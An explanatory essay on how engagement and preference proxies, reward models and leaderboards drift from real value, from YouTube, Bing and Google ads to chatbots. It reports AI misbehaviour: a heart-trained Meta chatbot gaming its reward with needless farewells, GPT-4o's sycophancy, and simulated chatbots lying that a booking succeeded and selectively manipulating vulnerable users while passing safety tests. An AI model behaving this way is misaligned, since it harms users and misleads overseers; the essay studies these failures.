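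YouTube now also asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Time spent on a video counts as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. If someone watches an hour of clips they rate two stars and a 20-minute lecture they rate five, they have 80 minutes of watch time and 20 minutes of valued watchtime.

Most people don't answer the surveys, so YouTube trained a model on the available answers to predict what everyone else would say. This model is very close to a reward model, but it is trained on survey answers instead of preference labels. These answers have an advantage over most preference labels because viewers rate a video they chose and have already watched.

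YouTube checks the model against survey answers held out of the training data. This shows how well the model predicts survey respondents' answers about videos the recommender chose to show them. If viewers who regret the time they spent watching are less likely to respond, the model may overestimate their satisfaction, and the check wouldn't reveal it.

Viewers can also give high ratings to videos that a company doesn't want to promote. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, reported that loyal fans tend to give glowing survey responses, even for stars whom advertisers and critics find troubling. On a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, likes outnumbered dislikes by more than 30 to 1 on its five latest videos. Ratings can also be misleadingly low, because groups of viewers sometimes coordinate dislikes and bad survey answers to sabotage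 a video.

For news and factual topics, YouTube therefore went back to human raters. They judge whether videos are authoritative or "borderline" according to published guidelines, and a model learns to imitate their judgements. YouTube writes that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat, but that it still doesn't want to recommend such videos. After it began demoting borderline videos in 2019, the time US viewers spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

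Demoting videos doesn't always reduce watch time. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. These are the company's own figures, and the Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because YouTube doesn't publish the weights it gives to each signal. The weights may also vary by device. According to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, time spent may matter more on a television, and a like may carry more information on a phone, where it is easier to press.

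### The Bing bug that raised revenue

Some signals go up because a product has become worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. These measured two of the company's main goals, so by these measures the bug looked like a large improvement.

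People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, as Smith and Kantor's participants did when given deliberately poor results. They also clicked on more advertisements, which had become more relevant compared with the results beside them. Kohavi and colleagues liken the effect to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere.

To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three parts:

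queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show whether a change is good. Queries per session should usually fall if people find answers faster, but they also fall if people give up. Sessions per user should rise if the change is good, because satisfied people come back. Bing made sessions per user a key part of how it judges experiments.

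Suppose a typical user has ten sessions a month with two queries each, or 20 queries. A bug raises the number of queries per session to 2.4, so the monthly total rises to 24. If the user then gets annoyed and has only eight sessions the next month, the total falls to 19.2, lower than before the bug. An experiment that ends after two weeks may show only the rise.

Sessions per user is only one of several measures of user experience that Bing weighs against revenue, as Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in *Introduction and Motivation*. Long-term measures can also be hard to use. For several of Bing's key metrics, running an experiment for longer didn't make the estimated percentage change more precise, so a team can't always get a clear answer by waiting.

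### Effects that take months to appear

Google's advertising team wanted to measure delayed reactions that short experiments miss. People who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them, which is called ads blindness. Showing more advertisements might raise revenue by 10% at first, but if users then become 12% less likely to click, revenue falls to 1.10 × 0.88, or about 97% of its original level.

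Running the experiment for longer isn't enough to measure a slow change in behaviour. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains that the immediate effect of a change also varies with the seasons and with other updates, which can hide the slower change in behaviour.

To solve this, Google shows one group the usual number of advertisements for several months and the other group more, then shows both groups identical pages. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from their earlier experience, because nothing else distinguishes the groups.

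This design gives no results until the experiment ends, so the team added a second comparison. Each day, a new random set of users who normally see the standard pages gets the version with more advertisements. These users see the same version as the long-term group but aren't used to it, so comparing the two groups each day shows how behaviour changes while the experiment is still running.

The team found that people clicked more after a period of good advertisements and less after a period of bad ones. It then built a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term measures. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) reports that the important measures are the relevance of the advertisements and the quality of the pages they link to. The model is another learned proxy, and the team had very few data points to fit it to because each took about three months to collect. But unlike most reward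 models, it was fitted to a measured long-term outcome.

Google used the results to change how it ranks ads, and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. It reports that this was good for users and the business.

The same design would suit a chatbot. A company could give two groups different models for three months, then give everyone the same model and compare how often each group checks its answers or which decisions each group brings to it. A difference would show that the earlier models had changed people's habits, though the company would still have to decide whether the change was good for them.

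### Time that users would rather not spend

Even over the long term, what people use isn't always what they value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could refill the bowl because the guest obviously likes chips, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad instead, the host could safely assume that the guest wanted more.

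In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's preferences count as the real ones. While the reflective self is still interested, each item, such as a post or a video, is worth v to it on average. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Each item also means giving up W, the value of what the user could have done instead. With probability p, the impulsive self continues to the next item, whether or not the reflective self wants to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place.

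These assumptions give the following averages:

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items that the user wanted, and the second part covers the items consumed after interest had ended. With v at 2 and W at 1, five versions of a feed compare like this:

| Version of the feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
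|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 9 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Very tempting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more tempting still | 0.90 | 0.92 | 21.5 | −1.5 |
| More interesting | 0.95 | 0.50 | 21 | 19 |

Two of these feeds have visits of about 20 items, but one is worth 1 to the user and the other 19. An experiment that measured visit length couldn't distinguish them. In the fourth version, a visit is worse than not visiting, so the reflective self stops opening the app and use drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users of a platform suddenly delete their accounts.

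In the model, the reflective self decides whether to return, which is a reason to trust return visits more than long ones. But return visits show only that a visit has some value, not how much. In the table, the user keeps coming back while the value of a visit falls from 9 to 1.

These problems arise in the model even though the company running the platform wants only to make its users happy, because it assumes that people choose what they want. However, a company can't observe p or q directly, and it is debatable whether the reflective self should always take priority. Someone who planned to work and spent the evening laughing at videos may not regret it. Surveys like YouTube's can help because they ask people for an opinion after the temptation has passed.

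### Inferring value from several signals

Milli and colleagues tried to solve a different part of the problem, which is how much weight to give each signal. Recommender engineers usually choose the weights themselves, as X does for likes and replies. Milli and colleagues treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each person and post, and estimated

P(user values the post | everything the user did with it)

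To connect value to behaviour, "From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" needs one action with a known meaning, which it calls an anchor. For Twitter, it uses pressing the "See less often" button and assumes that people don't value the tweets they press it on.

A simplified example shows how the anchor helps. Suppose people value half of all tweets and press the button on 1% of all tweets. Since they press it only on tweets they don't value, they press it on 2% of those. Now suppose they press it on 0.2% of the tweets they have retweeted and 0.8% of those they have replied to. If the 2% rate for unvalued tweets holds in both groups, they don't value 10% (0.2/2) of the tweets they retweeted and 40% (0.8/2) of those they replied to. A retweet therefore implies a 90% chance that the person values the tweet, and a reply implies a 60% chance.

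The full method allows the rate at which people press the button to differ between groups. It estimates the differences by comparing tweets that Twitter recommended at random with tweets that its algorithm chose, on the assumption that people value fewer of the random ones. Using data from millions of users, it found that a retweet is stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply stronger than a click. It can also infer value from combinations of actions, which a fixed list of weights can't do.

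Milli and colleagues started from the position that engagement and value are different things, so they qualitatively reviewed whether their estimates made sense instead of testing whether engagement went up. That is consistent with their position, but it leaves no single number to show that the method works.

The method also depends on the choice of anchor. People press "See less often" when something annoys them, and flattery seldom does. If a chatbot developer used thumbs-down as the anchor, flattering answers would get few thumbs-down ratings, and the method would probably classify those answers as valuable.

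### Meta's chatbot and the heart button

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot directly on one usage signal, the heart reaction, which Meta AI users give to about 0.1% of answers. The team chose it partly because it was associated with users staying active. When the share of answers a user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active 8 to 14 days later were 8% higher. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%, and more thumbs-down went with lower odds.

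People who like a product from the start probably give more hearts and also stay longer, so this doesn't show that getting more hearts makes people stay. Even if it did, the effect would be tiny, because raising the rate of hearts by a quarter would move it from 0.1% to 0.125%, far less than ten percentage points.

The team then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They tested it on ten versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained to earn hearts. Each version's average score on the same 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. This is the best evidence for usage signals. Such a model lets a developer predict how users will react to a new version before release, and few offline tests based on raters have been checked so directly against live users.

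Next, the team used the reward model in training, together with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

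The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a plausible range from about 1% to 19%. That range may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although the same people sent many of them.

The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. It also started saying goodbye. People often give a heart to the last message of a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

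This resembles position bias. Whether a message gets a heart depends on when it comes in the conversation as well as how good it is, but the reward model attributed hearts entirely to the wording. Shuffling search results separates the effect of position from that of quality, but researchers can't reorder the messages in a conversation in the same way.

Han and colleagues prevented the familiar problem of answers growing longer. They had checked beforehand that the reward model didn't much favour longer answers, and answer length barely changed. They had less success with refusals, which users rarely give a heart even when refusing is right. Filtering the training data made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

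The loss of helpfulness is harder to interpret because the helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on raters' choices. If raters and users want different things, some of the 16% loss could reflect the raters' taste. The pointless goodbyes suggest that at least part of the loss was real. For future work, the team proposes counting predicted hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores.

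### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

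A small change in weights can be enough to make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. Suppose the flattering answer scores 0.3 points lower on the main reward and 1 point higher on predicted thumbs-up. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and thumbs-up 20%, the frank answer scores higher by 0.04. At 70% and 30%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.09. After enough training, the policy would usually write whichever answer scores higher.

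The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. Results on fixed sets of prompts, including those that tested behaviour, were generally good. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI discourages the behaviour in its Model Spec and its researchers had been discussing the risk. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said that this one felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy.

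OpenAI chose between the testers' impressions and the metrics, and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

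Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Four employees said that users preferred one candidate for the April update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had warned that HH felt off. Three employees said the team had set up a channel to discuss HH's sycophancy, which suggests the warning was clearer than the one in OpenAI's account.

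If this reporting is right, return visits, the measure Bing chose as a safeguard, didn't work here. They help expose poor search results because those drive people away, but flattery can bring people back. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also said they were more willing to return to the flattering model. The *Times* describes a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT with 981 participants, in which the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, but the result is still a reason not to treat heavy use as proof of benefit.

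A longer experiment might have shown users getting tired of the praise. But OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a three-month study of each, like Google's, would have taken longer than the average gap between updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may be difficult. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from individual answers.

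OpenAI has also committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if nobody can measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It is adding tests for sycophancy and sometimes an early trial with volunteers. These rules let human judgement overrule usage signals, much as YouTube's raters can overrule viewers' satisfaction, but they only help if managers are willing to delay a popular model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent employees a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

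Users' reactions are still useful despite this episode. OpenAI still values thumbs data because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users' complaints helped expose the problem within days, after the company's own tests had missed it. Reactions that did harm when used as a reward were helpful as a warning, probably because the policy had no chance to adapt to complaints that came after its training.

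### When only a few users are susceptible

The flattery in the April update was easy to notice because everybody got it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training on user feedback could produce harmful behaviour that most users never see. They trained a small Llama model over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

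In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of travelling. In another setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and users gave good feedback if it supported a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs. Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

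The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving the others suitable advice. An average rating would hardly reveal this. At that rate, someone who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

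These users were easier to identify than real ones would be, because the researchers had a language model write backgrounds implying that the users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The researchers also deliberately made the feedback easy to exploit. The experiment shows that the incentive can produce such targeting, but not how often it happens in products.

Real vulnerable groups can be much smaller than 2% of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these problems. But a random sample of 1,000 users would include nobody from this group about half the time, so a company that wants to know how its model responds to them has to look for them specifically.

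Williams and colleagues also tried two common remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which could make it look safer than it was. Using an LLM judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though in some cases the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the judge missed.

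## How a measure loses its meaning over time

A proxy can get worse even if nobody trains a model on it. Arena, the company behind the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, had this problem with its Steerability score for AI agents. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the score measured only how often a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. Suppose an older model makes 20 mistakes in 100 conversations and fixes 16 of them, while a newer one makes 4 and fixes 3. The older model scores 80% and the newer one 75%, although the newer one leaves one mistake unfixed instead of four. Because the newest models need fewer corrections, the score had become a worse guide to quality even though its formula hadn't changed. In September 2026 Arena changed the score to cover every turn it can judge.

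Proxy drift is a change over time in how well a proxy tracks its target while the proxy's formula stays the same. Overoptimisation happens within a training run, and a developer can limit it by stopping earlier or strengthening the KL penalty. Drift takes months or years and comes from changes in the systems the proxy measures, the people who want to score well, the users or the raters. One way to respond to drift is to change the formula, as YouTube did when it replaced views with watch time.

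### Judgements that cover only old systems

Because TREC counts documents outside the pool as irrelevant, a new system can score lower for returning a relevant document that the pool missed. Suppose the pool for a query contains two relevant pages, with grades of 3 and 2. A new system returns an excellent page from outside the pool, followed by these two. Under the old judgements, its results have grades of 0, 3 and 2, so its nDCG is 0.67. An older system that returns only the two known pages, in the right order, gets 1.0. If a rater then gave the new page a 3, the new system would get 1.0 and the older one 0.69.

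Search researchers call this pooling bias. To estimate it, they treat the documents that only one group of systems found as irrelevant, as if that group had never contributed to the pool, and check how far its scores fall. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) applies this test to six families of search models. On the TREC-COVID dataset, the bias reversed the order of 10 pairs of systems and lowered one system's nDCG@10 by 0.055. It reversed 8 pairs on FiQA. It reversed none on NQ, probably because the families had found many of the same documents there. Judging the new documents whenever a system joined removed all the errors, but the design almost guarantees this, because an error is defined as a difference from the order obtained when every document is judged.

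Relevance judgements can also stay useful for a long time, as TREC-8's did. Pooling assumes that the top results of many different, effective systems will include most of the relevant documents. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) gives two reasons to doubt this assumption. It cites signs from a 2017 TREC track that neural systems were more likely than traditional ones to find a relevant document that no other system had found, and work in which pools that were too small for their collection favoured systems that matched the words in a topic's title. A collection's age therefore matters less than how varied and deep its pools were.

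A reward model has a similar problem with answers unlike those in its training data, but it extrapolates a score instead of giving them a zero, so its errors can go either way. Pooling bias puts new systems at a disadvantage, whereas a reward model may overrate an unfamiliar kind of answer, and training then makes such answers more common. The gaps are also harder to notice. An engineer can count the unjudged documents in a search system's top ten, but a reward model gives every answer a score, even if that score is little more than a guess.

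Developers can reduce the problem by collecting new labels on the current policy's answers. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022, updating their reward models and policies about once a week. In a comparison with equal amounts of data, raters preferred the policy whose reward model was trained partly on these later labels. Meta also collected labels in weekly batches for Llama 2 in 2023. It warned in its technical report that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if the model is never trained on the newest policy's answers.

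These are the developers' own reports, and they don't show how many rounds are worth running. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula implies that going from one round to four would help as much as going from four to sixteen, but they didn't test it for repeated rounds.

### Publishers learn what ranks

Early search engines ranked pages partly by how often they contained the words in a query, so some site owners repeated popular words hundreds of times, sometimes in white text on a white background. Google relied more on links from other sites. Links were a fairly good sign of quality as long as people linked mainly to pages they found useful, but site owners then began to buy and swap them. Search engine optimisation, the work of making pages rank higher, includes such tricks as well as useful changes like clearer titles.

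Suppose 70 of 100 good pages have many links, but only 10 of 100 poor ones do. A page with many links is good 88% of the time. If 60 more poor pages buy links, this falls to 50%. The search engine still counts links the same way, and the good pages are as good as before, but the count no longer helps tell good pages from poor ones.

Publishers now also adapt pages so that chatbots will cite them, which researchers call generative engine optimisation. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated what happens when many publishers do this repeatedly. They took 20 queries in each of six domains, including shopping, news and debate, with 5 to 10 documents per query. Each round had three steps:

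1. A Gemini model ranked the documents.
2. A statistical model compared the top 10% with the rest on 25 features, such as length, readability and number of citations, and picked the five that best predicted success.
3. A GPT model rewrote about 29% of the other documents to resemble the winners on those five features, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged.

The ranker stayed the same for all 20 rounds, so any drift had to come from the documents. A Claude model graded their accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The team also had the ranker write answers with citations, and a cited document outranked an uncited one about 85% of the time, so rank was a reasonable proxy for visibility in a chatbot.

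At the start, documents that resembled the winners tended to be slightly better. After 20 rounds, the correlation between resemblance and quality had fallen in all six domains, by 0.068 on average, with the smallest drop for books (0.018) and the largest for web pages (0.107). To check whether rewriting alone was responsible, the team repeated the simulation with randomly chosen features. This time the correlation rose slightly for shopping and debate, but for news it fell by 0.036, about a third of the 0.104 drop in the main experiment. Some of the decline for news may therefore come from rewriting of any kind.

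The drift was mild, and the correlation stayed positive in every domain. Average quality barely changed in several domains and rose for shopping. The simulated publishers knew more about what the ranker rewarded than real publishers do, and they didn't plan ahead or react to competitors. The simulation shows that a fixed ranker's preferences can become a weaker sign of quality without the pages getting worse, but it can't show how fast this happens on the real web.

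### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, compare two anonymous answers and vote. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the votes into a score for each model. Because visitors keep writing new prompts, a developer can't simply memorise the test. But a high ranking is good publicity, so developers have a reason to find out what visitors like.

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that Meta called an "experimental chat version" reached second place on a leaderboard. The leaderboard's operators wrote, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". This version dropped to fifth when the operators' style control adjusted for features such as length and formatting, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The version Meta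 released publicly came 32nd, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

The rules hadn't specifically forbidden customised versions, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. It is hard to tell how much of the fall to 32nd place came from visitors' taste in style, because the two versions may also have differed in ability.

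*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined a broader practice in which developers could test several versions of a model under code names and publish only the best one's score. The team found 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, just before Llama 4 came out, and 10 from Google between January and March. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

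Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical. To show this, the team entered the same small model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena's operators replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the best score is taking advantage of this noise.

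The two sides disagreed about how large the advantage is. Singh and colleagues estimated it in simulations at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena replied that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary, and estimated the inflation at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena's estimate is plausible for identical versions, because if each score is typically off by 5 points, the best of 50 will be about 11 points too high on average. Arena also pointed out that the inflation disappears as new visitors vote on the released model.

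Real differences between versions don't disappear, however. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, one scored 1059 and the other 1097, with nine models between them, though the margins of error overlapped slightly. Arena considers it good if testing helps developers find their best model. The benefit to users depends on whether the version that wins the most votes is also the most useful, and more votes of the same kind can't settle that.

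Developers can also train on prompts that they receive from the site. Singh and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena:

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
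| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that training a model on Chatbot Arena data improved its results on ArenaHard but not on MMLU, and treated this as a sign of overfitting. Arena objected that a language model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result wasn't clear evidence about human votes. MMLU is also a poor test of whether answers to open-ended questions have become more useful, so some of the improvement may have been real.

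Arena has since changed some of its rules. Since September 2025, it has labeled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. Under the April 2026 policy, developers can also get a score for a model shortly before release, but only if they confirm in writing that they will release the identical model. All developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit private versions, for example to three at a time.

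### Users and their questions change

The Arena score also depends on who visits and what they ask. Singh and colleagues found that the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The share in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" simulated how a change in the mix of tasks affects rankings, using four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type, but only 20% on the second. If 80% of prompts are of the first type, B wins 76% of its battles with D. If only 20% are, B wins 34%, although neither model has changed. When D was retired before the mix shifted, it could not win the later battles, and the final ranking of the four models was different from when D stayed. On the real site, the paper found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while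 the official list of retired models included only 47. Arena now keeps a public list of every model it retires from battles.

Individual users can change too, partly because of the system they use. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models this. In its model, each user has preferences that give every item a value. The recommender shows a list of items, the user picks one, and what the user has seen can change the preferences that guide their next choice.

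Suppose a user initially values a cooking video at 0.6 and a political rant at 0.4. Ten cooking videos are worth 6. But the user develops a taste for rants by watching them, so the first three are worth 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the next seven 0.9 each, for a total of 8.1. A recommender that maximises the value of the next video only shows cooking. One that maximises the total over ten videos shows rants, and its engagement figures make it look like the better recommender.

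To detect such a change, Carroll and colleagues compare the value of the chosen items under two sets of preferences:

shift = sum over items of (value under the user's new preferences − value under "safe" preferences)

If the user's taste for rants would otherwise have stayed at 0.4, the ten rants would have been worth 4, so the shift is 4.1. It is difficult to decide which preferences count as safe. One option is the preferences the user started with, but people's tastes also change naturally, so the team also proposed using the preferences the user would develop if the recommendations were random.

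A company could estimate the shift before releasing a new recommender. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on past choices to predict how preferences would change, then simulated how users would react to the new system. This worked almost as well as knowing the true rules for how preferences changed. By their measure, a recommender trained for long-term engagement did 35% worse than one that considered only the next choice, which did 40% worse than one with a penalty for shifting preferences.

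These experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence real recommenders have. The penalty can also discourage welcome changes, because someone who comes to love opera through good recommendations has also moved away from their "natural" preferences.

There is little direct evidence on whether using a chatbot changes which answers people prefer. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a model more after a flattering exchange, but didn't test whether they later preferred more flattering answers. The month-long study by OpenAI and MIT looked at people's mental and social well-being rather than their preferences. Google's work on ads blindness showed that using a product for months can change what people click, so a similar effect in chatbot users would not be surprising.

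Researchers could test whether using a model changes people's preferences by having the same people compare the same pairs of answers before and after using different models for several months. If users of a flattering model came to prefer flattery, new labels from them would make a reward model better at predicting their choices, but training a policy with that reward model might move it further from what they originally wanted.

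### Standards and raters change

Google regularly revises its manual for raters. If a new edition moved a common type of page from Moderately Meets to Slightly Meets, the average rating would fall even though users saw the same results. A correct grade can also become outdated without a rule change, because a page about the newest iPhone is out of date once Apple releases another.

Language model developers face an additional problem when they train on labels from different periods together. Suppose raters followed one version of OpenAI's Model Spec last year and follow a stricter one this year. If the dataset doesn't show which version each rater followed, the version becomes part of the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe, and the reward model learns a mixture of the two standards. The developer could remove the old labels or give the reward model the version as an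 input, but only if someone recorded it.

A change in who votes, or how, can have a similar effect. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from the 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats that it had turned into battles between two models. The prompts were longer and harder than usual, and voters showed two new biases, favouring the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been chatting with.

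Arena corrected for both biases by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. In simplified form, the first correction is

P(left answer wins) = sigmoid(r_left − r_right + c)

If voters choose the left answer 52.5% of the time when both are equally good, c is 0.1, and the bias no longer distorts the models' scores. This works only for biases that someone has noticed and can describe.

Raters may also ask a language model for help. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33 to 46% of crowd workers did so when summarising texts. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so the share may be lower for preference labels. Liu and colleagues allowed their raters to consult language models. But if raters secretly copy the same model's choices, they will agree more often, and the developer may conclude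 that the instructions have improved. The developer is then paying human rates for AI labels that carry the model's biases.

### Keeping a measure up to date

Search companies and researchers have several ways to limit drift, and some language model developers use similar ones:

| Remedy | Use in search | Known use for language models |
|---|---|---|
| New judgements | TREC builds new collections, and researchers can judge documents that new systems find | Anthropic and Meta have collected labels on their newest models' answers |
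| Retired tests | NIST discourages use of the 2021 Deep Learning collection | RewardBench 2 replaced the original benchmark's prompts |
| Dated guidelines | Google publishes dated editions of its manual | OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec |
| Repeated items | Bing regrades a fixed set of queries | Widely used preference datasets rarely repeat comparisons |

The last column covers only public information. The largest developers publish few details of how they manage raters, so they may do much more internally.

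New judgements keep a test relevant but make scores harder to compare over time. Retiring a test has the same drawback, and it isn't obvious when to do it. Parry and colleagues suggest that a collection may have expired once systems score as well on it as new human raters would. Putting dates on guidelines shows when the standard changed, but not by how much. When Arena changed its Steerability score, it promised to recalculate past scores under the new definition so that people could compare old and new models. It can do this because it kept the conversations. A developer that kept only the winning and losing answers, without the reasons for each choice, would need new raters to recalculate its scores.

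Repeated items, often called anchors, help separate changes in raters from changes in models. Suppose that raters in January choose the longer answer in 50% of 400 fixed pairs, and raters in July choose it in 60% of the same pairs. The pairs did not change, so the difference must come from the raters, their instructions or chance, and chance would rarely produce a difference this large. Without the anchors, a developer might think a new model's longer answers were better.

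Anchors have to stay secret, or raters and models may learn them. They also can't show how well raters or reward models handle new kinds of answers, and a newer product from Arena shares this second limit. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company has ranked models since July 2026 with reward models built on millions of its users' past preferences. Developers get a score without waiting for new votes, but the reward models will still need new votes as language models start to write answers unlike those that past users compared.
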